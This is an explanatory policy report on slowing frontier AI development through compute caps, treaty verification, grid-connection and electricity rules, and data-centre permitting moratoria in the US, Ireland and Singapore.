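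Other researchers would impose a *deployment lag*, under which a company could do AI research only with models that were, say, nine months old. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate a compute cap as about as good as a lag, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag has more effect in the long run. Auditors would also need compute records to check compliance with a lag, since a company could otherwise run its newest model on hidden chips.

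Lifland makes a similar point about requiring approval for each training run. He also warns that if companies could not train but kept improving their algorithms, they might store up the improvements and release them all at once. This is his main reason for limiting research as well as training.

### Anthropic's own disclosure

Anthropic has already published some figures of this kind. It released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on 17 September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown. One of the three measurements was how the company allocates compute, which it called "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

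From 13 to 20 July, about 6 percent of Anthropic's research and development compute went to safety work, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic called the figure conservative because it excluded compute for safety classifiers and for any work that improved both safety and ability. It also pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the percentage is a poor measure of effort.

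Dean and Larsen's example gives almost the same share. Other research accounts for 4 of the 68 points allocated to research before the change, or 5.9 percent, and 11 of 30 afterwards, or 37 percent.

Their plan would require much more information than Anthropic published. Anthropic's figure covers about a week and had no outside verification, though the company plans to give evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its own risk assessors. Press reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 describes it as the safety share of research done by AI, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of research compute used by AI-driven work. A standard disclosure format would avoid such confusion.

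Anthropic's stock-market filing covers a longer period, the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in those six months, most of it on research and development, and estimated that less than a third went to serving customers. Because these figures are costs rather than chip-hours, they give only a rough measure of how the compute was divided. But a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. Dean and Larsen propose first putting disclosures in the safety frameworks that California requires, then moving them to financial reports or another channel with real liability.

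### Deciding what counts as capabilities research

A tool that finds mistakes in a model's reasoning could help a researcher notice that the model is deceiving its users, but it could also help her employer train a more capable model. Dean and Larsen would count work on such a tool as capabilities research because it has some effect on ability. Anthropic also excluded work with both effects from its safety figure.

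Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, set three tests for a definition: restricting the activities it covers should slow progress substantially, the slowdown should persist even if companies relabel their projects to get round the definition, and experts should largely agree on how to classify each activity. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities research would pass all three, but they reject that option because it would leave no compute for safety research or for public access to models.

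They accept that the boundary will be fuzzy, and would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. They also think auditors can mostly ignore activities that use very little compute. This keeps the audit manageable, but Barnett found that many important algorithms took little compute to develop, which suggests that some valuable research would escape the cap.

A broad definition also discourages safety research that happens to make models more useful. An earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, tried to avoid this problem by requiring publication. Companies would have to spend, for example, at least 70 percent of their compute on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research whose code and results they published. A company that used the research share to improve its models would pay for the work and then give the results to its competitors.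 The auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published everything.

But publication can make the research less relevant, because a company will not want to test its most advanced methods if it has to reveal them. AI Futures Project would therefore allow some redactions and start with a requirement of about 5 percent, low enough that companies would do little harm if they spent all of it on capabilities.

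### A treaty with compute limits

A cap in one country does not bind developers elsewhere. Anthropic has conceded that a pause would probably need something like Cold War arms treaties, and that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, according to The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*.

Scher and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitored those from 10^22 FLOP up to that limit. Owners would have to register any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which is two standard servers. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second:

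- 10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) = 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days
- 10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) = 160 million seconds, or about 5 years

Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore reach the monitored range in under three weeks, but would need years to break the ban. Registration would cover far more owners than any rule so far has, since the American rule of November 2026 starts at about 760 H100s.

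The ban's limit is also well below current practice. Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, about four times the limit if its chips ran at the same assumed speed. People could keep using existing models that are safe, but developers could not train a new model on the scale of V3.

Better algorithms would let developers do more with 10^24 FLOP, so the draft also prohibits research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Such research is much harder to check than a training run, because a researcher can develop an idea on a few chips or on paper. Scher and colleagues think that their agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

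*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, considers how rival states could check large-scale training and deployment without exposing their secrets. It describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices attached to the hardware to record network traffic or measure physical signals such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work.

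The three layers that rely on people need no new hardware, so states could begin with them. Baker and colleagues think the technical layers need more research, because some of the technology has yet to be built or thoroughly tested against attack.

Until the technical layers are ready, a violation would be more likely to go undetected. If each layer had an even chance of catching a violation, independently of the others, a violator would escape three layers one time in eight and all six one time in 64. But the layers could fail together, for instance if a government ran a secret site with carefully chosen staff.

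### Secrecy, cost and consent

Companies and governments could object that verification would expose their secrets. To decide whether a job is capabilities research, an auditor may have to read the code, which is among a developer's most valuable property. Under Dean and Larsen's plan, the public would see only percentages, methods and short project descriptions, but the auditor would see much more.

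A treaty that limits the number of operations can be less intrusive because a meter or sealed processor could confirm the total without revealing the model. Until those devices are ready, inspectors from a rival country would need more access than most governments would allow at a military data centre. Neutral clusters would help replay training runs, but someone would still have to move secret weights and data there safely.

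The direct costs of verification would be small compared with a frontier developer's spending, but a slowdown could be expensive. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company recovers some of the cost of the slowdown because it has about 2.7 times as much compute to sell to customers. It is uncertain whether customers would buy that much at current prices and with fewer new models.

Some politicians may worry more about losing to China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main American advantage is having nine times as much AI compute, not a few months' lead in research. If American companies used 20 percent of their compute for capabilities research and Chinese companies used 66 percent, the Americans would still have 2.7 times as much compute for that research. This advantage is less secure if China pools its chips while American companies compete,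 or if export controls stop working.

Some proposed controls would also make it harder to get states to consent to a treaty. Engineers could design chips that need a regularly renewed licence and drop to 1 percent of their normal speed when it expires. A country that bought such chips would depend on whoever issued the licences. Ansari considers this dependence a more serious objection than the technical ones. Some researchers suggest requiring several governments to agree before anyone can disable a chip, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

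Monitoring requires states to give up less control, because it can expose a violation without letting a foreign government switch off their computers. A country that thinks it is winning would still have to concede a lot. Ansari warns that the opportunity may be temporary, because hardware controls are practical only while a few companies make the advanced chips, and the research needed to develop the controls could take about as long as that concentration lasts.

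## Using grid connection and electricity rules

Chips that can prove what they are computing may be years away, but large data centres already depend on a heavily regulated industry for their electricity. Utilities and their regulators can delay a data centre's connection, charge for it, attach conditions or refuse it. So far they have used these powers to prevent blackouts and protect other customers' bills, not to control AI.

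### How a data centre gets its power

Suppose a developer wants 100 megawatts for a new site, enough for about 71,000 H100 chips. It applies to the local utility, stating the location, the power needed and the start date. Engineers study whether the existing lines, transformers and power plants could serve the site at peak demand, and what the utility would have to build if they could not. The developer then signs a connection agreement, which settles who pays for new equipment and when the power will arrive. Once the site is running, its operator pays for electricity under a *tariff*, a set of prices and terms that a regulator has approved.

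| Step | What a regulator can do |
|---|---|
| Application | Charge a fee and reject speculative requests |
| Grid study | Delay the project or approve only part of the power |
| Connection agreement | Require deposits, backup generators or equipment for cutting the supply |
| Tariff | Set prices and minimum payments |
| Operation | Order the site to use less power in an emergency |

Energy Central's *As data centers jostle to get on Texas' grid* gives an example of partial approval: a developer asks for 500 megawatts by 2028 and gets 100 while the utility upgrades its lines. The first 100 megawatts could power the 10^26 FLOP run from the earlier example, which would take about 40 days on 71,000 H100s.

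In the United States, states regulate electricity sales to final customers, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale markets. Most of Texas has a separate grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) and largely outside FERC's authority.

### Texas: deposits, emergency cuts and an audit

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which became law in June 2025, covers new or expanded sites that would use more than 75 megawatts. Applicants have to:

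- pay at least $100,000 for the first grid study
- show that they own, lease or otherwise control the site
- provide money or other security towards the transmission lines they need
- disclose any similar request in Texas that might lead them to change or drop this one

The last duty matters because a developer can apply in several places but build in only one, which makes future demand look larger than it will be. The law has no fine of its own, and its main sanction is that developers who do not meet the standards do not get a connection.

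SB 6 also creates two emergency powers. When ERCOT has to order controlled blackouts, utilities must be able to cut off most customers that join the high-voltage grid after 2025. The second power applies to sites above 75 megawatts whose backup generators could cover at least half their demand. Once ERCOT has used nearly every other service it can buy, it can have the utility order these sites to run their generators or use less power.

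Neither power would do much to stop an AI developer. A ten-hour electricity cut would lengthen a 100-day training run by about 0.4 percent if the developer had saved its progress, and a site with enough backup generators could keep computing throughout.

Applications surged despite the new duties. ERCOT received 225 requests in 2025 under a process designed for 40 to 50 projects (ABC13, *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*). Its queue had reached 438 gigawatts by June 2026, almost 90 percent of it for data centres (Walton, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*, 2026), and 474 gigawatts by August (Foley & Lardner, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026). The highest demand the Texas grid has met is about 85.5 gigawatts, so most of these projects are unlikely to get the power they requested.

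On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the grid-connection queue. DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026) explains that none could proceed until the audit was complete. ERCOT suspended the notices it was about to send to the first group of projects, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. ABC13's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026) reported that officials expected to examine 250 to 300 projects with a combined demand of 200 gigawatts.

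The research firm BNEF estimated that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data centres and cost the projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is up to about $300,000 per megawatt, or $30 million for a 100-megawatt site.

Texas softened its connection rules while the audit was under way. In September its Public Utility Commission dropped a non-refundable fee it had proposed in March and extended some deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026) put the abandoned fee at $50,000 per megawatt, or $5 million for a 100-megawatt site. Such a site will instead pay a flat $100,000 to start its study, plus a refundable security. It can also fall two years behind schedule before the utility must tell ERCOT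 that the site is not using its capacity.

ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December*). By 18 November, the state's environmental regulators were reviewing data-centre permits again (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). However, an environmental permit does not give a project a grid connection.

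### The federal energy regulator

In October 2025 the US energy secretary asked FERC to help large users connect to the grid faster. FERC responded on 18 June 2026 by ordering each of the six grid operators it regulates to show that its rules for large users were fair or propose better ones, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). FERC proposed defining a large user as a single commercial or industrial site with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, connected at 69 kilovolts or more. It asked for fair study procedures, a standard agreement on who pays for upgrades, and special services for customers willing to use less power at busy times.

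The orders did not themselves change any tariff (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). But FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to find them (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

FERC has also limited what grid operators can do. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, planned to cut power to large users that had not arranged matching new generation. In October FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

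The grid operators filed new proposals on 16 November. PJM now wants to study new power plants and new large users together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC also kept open a separate proceeding that could lead to nationwide rules, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

Regulators can sometimes get more from developers by offering faster grid connection than by threatening to refuse it. In June, for example, FERC approved a service from the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, that lets large users connect without waiting for network upgrades. In return, they must accept for up to seven years that the operator may interrupt their supply.

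### Who pays for the upgrades

The US House of Representatives passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 on 16 September 2026. The bill covers sites with a peak demand of 100 megawatts or more, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2026). State regulators would have to consider requiring these sites to pay the full extra cost of the power plants, transmission lines and local equipment they need, and to provide guarantees in case they leave. Groups representing steelmakers and other large electricity users dropped their objections after an amendment limited the bill to computing facilities, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026).

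States would only have to consider the standard, not adopt it, and the bill has no enforcement provision. Its sponsor, Gabe Evans, told the House that it "does not impose a federal mandate", as Broadband Breakfast reported. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would largely reinforce what states were already doing, according to Howland (2026), in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*. They did not expect the Senate to pass it before the November elections. The bill will lapse in January unless the Senate passes it first.

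A simplified example shows what such a rule could change. Suppose that:

- a utility's existing customers use 1,000 megawatts on average, half of it in 400,000 homes
- its transmission network costs $100 million a year
- a new 100-megawatt data centre needs $150 million of lines and substations, which cost $15 million a year to finance and maintain

Without a cost rule, the utility divides the new total of $115 million among all its customers according to how much power they use. With the rule, the data centre pays the whole $15 million for the new equipment plus its share of the existing network.

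| Yearly payment for transmission | Before the data centre | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | None | $10.5 million | $24.1 million |
| All other customers | $100 million | $104.5 million | $90.9 million |
| Average home | $125 | $131 | $114 |

Other customers pay more without the rule because the new equipment costs more per megawatt than the old network. If the new equipment cost less than $10 million a year, other customers would save money even without the rule, because the data centre would share the cost of the existing lines.

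These savings depend on the data centre staying. If it closed after five years, the other customers would pay for equipment they did not need. Some utilities therefore ask developers for payment guarantees and termination fees. According to Orrick, the guarantees often cover the first ten years. FERC approved an agreement of this kind between Amazon and the Pennsylvania utility PECO in November 2025.

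A rule about transmission costs also does not stop the price of electricity itself from rising. If competition for scarce power raised the price by 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average American home would pay about $21 more a year, more than it saves under the rule in this example. The House bill includes new power plants to address this, but it is harder to say which customer caused the need for a power plant than for a substation next to a data centre.

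The rule costs this data centre an extra $13.6 million a year. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, its 71,000 H100s would cost about $2.1 billion, so the yearly charge is less than 1 percent of the cost of the chips. Charging data centres for their upgrades can protect households, but it would hardly slow an AI developer.

### Ireland and the European Union

Data centres use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity, and for several years the country largely stopped connecting new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 its energy regulator adopted a policy that lets developers connect if they provide their own power. A new data centre requesting about 10 megawatts or more must have generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that can match its full demand and also supply the grid. It must also get at least 80 percent of its yearly electricity from new Irish renewable projects, after a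 transition period of several years. A data centre that refuses these terms gets no connection. The results will take years, because developers have to build the generators and the renewable projects.

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive has a much lower threshold but requires only reporting. Owners of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy and water use, waste heat and renewable power annually. About 390 H100s and their supporting equipment would reach that threshold, roughly half the number that the American export rule of November 2026 treats as significant. The first reports were due in September 2024. National governments set the penalties, and the public sees only figures combined across data centres.

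| Rule | Size that triggers it | Main duty | Penalty | Results by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas's SB 6 | 75 megawatts for most duties | Pay for a study, provide security, accept emergency cuts | No connection | A 474-gigawatt queue by August, then an audit |
| FERC's orders | 50 megawatts (proposed) | Grid operators must justify or reform their rules | FERC can impose its own rules | New proposals from grid operators |
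| US House bill | 100 megawatts | States must consider making data centres pay for upgrades | None | Passed by the House in September |
| Ireland's policy | About 10 megawatts | Provide matching generation or storage and use new renewables | No connection | Too early to judge |
| EU energy reporting | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Report energy and water use each year | Varies by country | Yearly reports since 2024 |

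### Whether electricity rules govern AI

These rules apply to sites based on how much power they use, which is a poor guide to whether they train frontier models. The 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example needs about 40 megawatts, so a data centre built for it would fall below all three American thresholds. A 100-megawatt site that only stores photographs and streams films would reach all of them.

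Electricity regulators could ask data centres about AI directly, but they have mostly asked about other things. The Texas audit covers power demand, water use, public subsidies, effects on the community and ownership, according to Seyfarth's *Texas Pauses Pending Data Center Grid Interconnections for Project-by-Project Audit* (2026). The EU's energy reports do not identify models either. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much energy each model used, but that duty is separate from the grid connection.

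An AI regulator could still learn a lot from a utility's files. A connection request gives the location and size of a data centre, often years before it has any chips. Texas also asks who owns it. However, SB 6 keeps much of this information confidential. For example, utilities can share what developers tell them about duplicate requests only with the state commission and ERCOT. An agency trying to find AI clusters would probably need a new legal right to see this information.

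None of the five rules makes a grid connection depend on AI safety. ABC News' *House passes bill aimed at addressing impact of data centers* (2026) reports the closest proposal, from members of Congress who want to halt construction of AI data centres until there are safeguards to make AI safe. That halt would apply to the whole industry, whereas a connection rule could set conditions for individual sites.

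A legislature could forbid utilities from connecting a large AI data centre unless an AI regulator had certified that the owner had registered the centre's chips and agreed to inspections. The utility would only have to check the certificate, so it would need no expertise in AI. These requirements could last as long as the connection, whereas export controls lose much of their force once the chips have arrived.

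Such a condition would probably need new legislation if it were imposed through a federal energy rule, because it would treat an AI data centre differently from a steelworks of the same size for reasons unrelated to electricity. FERC rejected PJM's plan partly because it appeared to discriminate between electricity customers, even though that plan concerned electricity supply. A utility that cut off a cloud data centre would also cut off cloud customers who had broken no rules. The threat is more credible before the site opens, when refusing a connection would harm only the developer and its investors.

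### Generating power on site

A developer can avoid many of these rules by generating its own electricity. It might put the data centre beside an existing power plant, build a new plant and keep a grid connection as backup, or stay off the grid completely.

Texas requires a review when a large new user wants to take power directly from an existing plant, because this can leave less electricity for everyone else. ERCOT has 120 days to study the arrangement once it has all the information. The Public Utility Commission then has 60 days to approve it, refuse it or set conditions, and if it misses the deadline the arrangement goes ahead. In July 2026 Texas approved an AI data centre beside a wind farm, on condition that the data centre could cut its power use quickly in an emergency (Wilden, 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*).

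That review covers only plants that had registered as stand-alone generators by 1 September 2025. A developer that builds a new gas plant for its data centre does not need the review, but it must follow the other rules if it also wants a large grid connection. If the data centre stays off the grid, regulators have no connection application, grid study or utility tariff to attach conditions to.

Some members of Congress want to make this route easier. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Nick Begich have introduced the DATA Act, which would exempt off-grid power systems from federal electricity regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Power Rule Exemptions for Data Center Makers Proposed in House* (2026). Must Read Alaska's *Begich Introduces Companion Bill to Meet Data Center Energy Demands* (2026) explains that the systems would have to be physically isolated from regulated utilities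 and the main grid. Supporters argue that data centres that never use the shared grid cannot raise other customers' bills. Their separation from the grid would also prevent a government from using it to influence what those data centres do.

Leaving the grid is expensive, because the owner needs spare generators for breakdowns and maintenance. But an AI company may accept the cost to start months earlier, as SpaceXAI did when it installed gas turbines for Colossus 2. More developers will do the same as grid queues get longer and connection conditions get stricter. Ireland's policy has a similar side effect, since a data centre that can match its full demand with its own generators is much less vulnerable to threats of disconnection.

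## Using building permits and moratoria

A data centre that generates its own electricity still needs land, a building and permission to run its generators. Local and regional authorities usually decide whether to approve these. By late 2026, hundreds of American communities had paused data-centre construction, New York State had stopped processing some permits for large sites, and members of Congress had introduced a bill to halt construction nationwide until AI safety laws were in place.

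### What planning law can decide

Suppose a developer wants to build a 100-megawatt data centre on farmland at the edge of an American town. The zoning code probably reserves the land for farming, so the county board has to change the code or grant special permission. It can refuse, or set conditions on the building's height, its distance from homes and the noise at the property line. The water utility has to agree to supply water for cooling. The backup generators, perhaps 40 diesel engines of 2.5 megawatts each, need an air-quality permit, often from the state.

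Officials can refuse a *discretionary* approval after weighing up the project, but they must grant a *ministerial* approval to anyone who meets the published standards. If a county's code treats a data centre as an ordinary warehouse, the approvals it needs may all be ministerial, in which case residents have little influence.

A moratorium gives a county time to rewrite its code. Without one, developers who hear that stricter rules are coming can apply early and claim a right to build under the old ones. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* describes such pauses as a chance to put more comprehensive protections in place, and notes that some places have banned data centres outright.

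Planning powers cover a building's effects on its surroundings, so a board that refused a data centre because of what AI models might do would probably struggle to defend the decision in court. State legislators have also mostly focused on these local effects. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that dislike of AI itself motivates some local activists but is almost entirely absent from state bills.

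### New York's pause

Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 on 14 July 2026, making New York the first state to pause permits for large data centres. The order tells the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to stop processing discretionary permits for building or expanding any data centre that can use 50 megawatts or more. These permits can cover air pollution, water and wetlands.

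The pause lasts until another department finishes a statewide review under New York's environmental review law. The review has to cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Hochul has said the review will take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

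The order exempts data centres used mainly for manufacturing, education, medical care or research, as well as any application that the department had declared complete before 14 July. It does not affect local permits, and Davis Polk (2026) adds that developers can still get ministerial state approvals. A large project that needs only local permits and ministerial approvals can therefore go ahead.

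The size limit also allows frontier training. Fifty megawatts can power about 36,000 H100 chips, which would finish the 10^26 FLOP run from the earlier example in 81 days. A site just under the limit would take only slightly longer.

New York's legislature wanted stricter rules, and on 4 June it passed a bill with a one-year moratorium on certain permits for sites of 20 megawatts or more. The vote was 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The bill would also add requirements on renewable energy, labour standards and public hearings. A member of Governor Hochul's staff called the bill complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act. The bill had not yet reached Hochul's desk on 2 December, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data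 Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026). Lawyers at Hodgson Russ, in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*, expected her to veto it by the end of the year.

Developers have several possible grounds for a lawsuit. In *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine asked whether a governor can suspend permit processing by order, whether the pause amounts to a new regulation made without the formal procedure, and whether companies that have already invested heavily have a right to continue. The firm was unsure whether anyone would sue.

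It is too early to measure the moratorium's effects. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) valued the affected projects at $10 billion, but some of that investment may only be delayed. By May 2026, data centres had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts to New York's grid, but such requests can far exceed what companies will build, as they have in Texas. The state does not have to publish its proposals on connecting large users until 12 February 2027, so most of the rules that the pause was meant to allow time to write do not exist yet.

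### State bills and local pauses

American states used to compete for data centres with tax breaks. Bernard, who tracks legislation for an environmental-justice group, compared 473 bills from the 2026 sessions with 308 from the previous few years. The share of bills that would create or increase incentives fell from 32 to 11 percent, and almost 90 percent of the newer bills dealt with problems that data centres cause or were at least less favourable to data centres.

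Legislatures had adopted only 47 of the measures by the end of July 2026. Sixteen of those imposed new regulations, nine cut back existing incentives and twelve involved studies or data collection.

Statewide moratoria have been even less successful. Long and Webb's *'I wouldn't call it panic'* (2026) reports that legislators proposed them in 15 states, but only the legislatures of Maine and New York had passed one by mid-July. The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) records that Maine's would have stopped data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. The governor vetoed it in April. New York's pause exists only because the governor acted alone, and a later governor could withdraw it the same way.

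Local governments have been much more active, though estimates of how many have paused construction vary widely:

- The National League of Cities found at least 76 that had tried to pass a moratorium or ban, most of them successfully, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026).
- The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom* gave a much higher figure in June.
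- Adhikari (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker*, counted 632 by September for GatherGov, a company that monitors the meetings of more than 9,000 cities and counties.

The counts differ partly because each group follows a different number of councils, and partly because the groups define moratoria differently. Bommarito (2026), in *Moratorium Nation*, counted 222 communities with moratoria in April, but included those on solar farms, wind turbines and batteries.

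Even the highest count is under 2 percent of America's roughly 39,000 counties, cities and towns. Most of the others have never had a proposal for a large data centre, so the percentage understates the obstacle in places with good power lines and cheap land. But a developer who loses in one county can usually find another that will take the project.

### The federal moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version (H.R. 9442) in June. The bill would stop the construction or upgrading of AI data centres nationwide until Congress passed laws meeting a list of conditions. It matters more to AI regulation than any local pause because its sponsors want to use construction as leverage to get AI safety law.

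A site would count as an AI data centre if its owner used it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It would also count if it had a capacity above 20 megawatts and either used liquid cooling or could deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack, about what two of Nvidia's standard eight-chip H100 servers draw. This test identifies AI hardware better than New York's, which covers any data centre of 50 megawatts, but it would still cover some supercomputers that scientists use for other work.

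The ban on upgrades could matter as much as the ban on new buildings. Judging by Epoch AI's figures for Google's Fort Wayne site, replacing H100s with the hardware used there would give an owner nearly three times the computing capacity for the same power. A permit system that covers only new or larger buildings would not apply to such a replacement. The federal halt would prevent it if "upgrading" includes replacing chips, which the bill does not make clear.

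Congress would have to pass laws that ensured all of the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and do not threaten workers, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the gains from AI, through policies to prevent job losses and to spread the companies' wealth.
- New data centres do not raise consumers' bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs and need the consent of nearby communities.

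One of these laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. The safety condition alone goes much further than current American law, which mostly requires developers to publish plans and report incidents.

A later Congress could lift the halt without meeting any of the conditions, because it can repeal an earlier law. The bill would still create leverage by changing what happens when Congress does nothing. Developers can currently build while legislators argue about safety, but under the bill they could not build until legislators agreed. That would give AI companies a strong reason to want some kind of law, though they might lobby for repeal or a weak replacement instead.

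The bill would also give the Department of Energy power to inspect sites and demand information. The department would have to publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre, covering water, energy, pollution, noise, jobs and finances. The list does not include chip numbers or training runs, so the reports would help local residents more than an AI safety regulator.

### The bill's export ban

If one country halts construction, companies may build in another. To prevent this, the bill would ban exports of chips, servers and networking equipment for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. The ban would start on the day the bill became law and also cover re-exports and transfers within a country.

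Hardly any country would qualify. The EU's AI Act does not require official approval of every AI product before release and has no rules for sharing AI companies' wealth. Allies such as Britain and Japan would probably lose access to the same chips as China, unless officials interpreted "comparable" loosely.

China could still use its own chips. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, told Long and Webb that a blanket moratorium would "hand AI over to China". Any such shift would take time, because Huawei has struggled to make enough chips. But Chinese production will probably grow, and countries that could no longer buy American chips would have good reason to order from Huawei. A long halt would therefore be much riskier for the United States than a short one, and the bill has no end date.

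### Support after the elections

*Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported in July that there was little interest in Congress in a moratorium on data centres. Democrats won both chambers in November. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) reports that voters also considered 41 local and state measures on data centres in ten states and backed restrictions in all but one.

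On 17 November a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for the bill to pass. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup of new* (2026) reported that the group included Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the House floor. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed a federal moratorium in June. If both become chairs in January, supporters of a moratorium will have influence over which bills advance.

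A moratorium has some Republican support. Senator Josh Hawley urged his party to pass one before it lost its majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). He has also investigated OpenAI over the July break-in, so his concerns extend beyond electricity bills. But the economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that a coalition demanding accountability is not necessarily prepared to stop construction nationally.

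Gallup found in March that seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centres in their own area, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* (2026). But some of them may be happy for a data centre to go elsewhere. Ballot measures also tend to appear where opposition is already strong.

The bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. President Trump favours rapid construction and would probably veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A national halt is therefore unlikely before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind or many more Republicans join Hawley.

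### Singapore's pause, 2019 to 2022

Singapore has already completed a national pause on new data centres. In 2019 its government stopped releasing state land for them and halted new development on land it had already leased out. It could do this as a landlord because the state owns most of the country's land. The government was responding to physical limits. Data centres used about 7 percent of Singapore's electricity in 2020, and the island has little room for new power plants.

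Projects approved before the pause went ahead, but space still became scarce. By 2023, property firms were reporting that less than 2 percent of data-centre capacity was vacant. Companies that already had data centres could charge more, so the pause favoured them over newcomers.

Singapore lifted the pause in January 2022 and replaced it with a competition. Applicants had to meet strict energy-efficiency standards and show how they would benefit the economy. In July 2023 officials chose four bids totalling about 80 megawatts, less than 6 percent of the 1.4 gigawatts that the country's data centres had by 2024. That year the government announced plans for at least 300 megawatts more.

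Much of the demand went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Johor had about 10 megawatts of data centres in 2021. By 2024 the research firm DC Byte counted about 1,600 megawatts, although this included sites that companies were still building or only planning.

The pause does not explain all of that growth. Johor had cheaper land and electricity, Malaysia's government courted investors, and the global rush to build data centres for AI began after Singapore had lifted its pause. But Singapore was still rationing new capacity during the rush, and Johor is close enough to serve many of the same customers. Johor would probably not have grown so fast if companies could have built freely in Singapore.

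The move also made American export controls harder to enforce. In November 2026, the United States added Malaysia and four other countries to its chip licensing rules. Singapore had no reason to consider this effect when it was trying to save electricity, but a government that uses a pause to control AI would have to.

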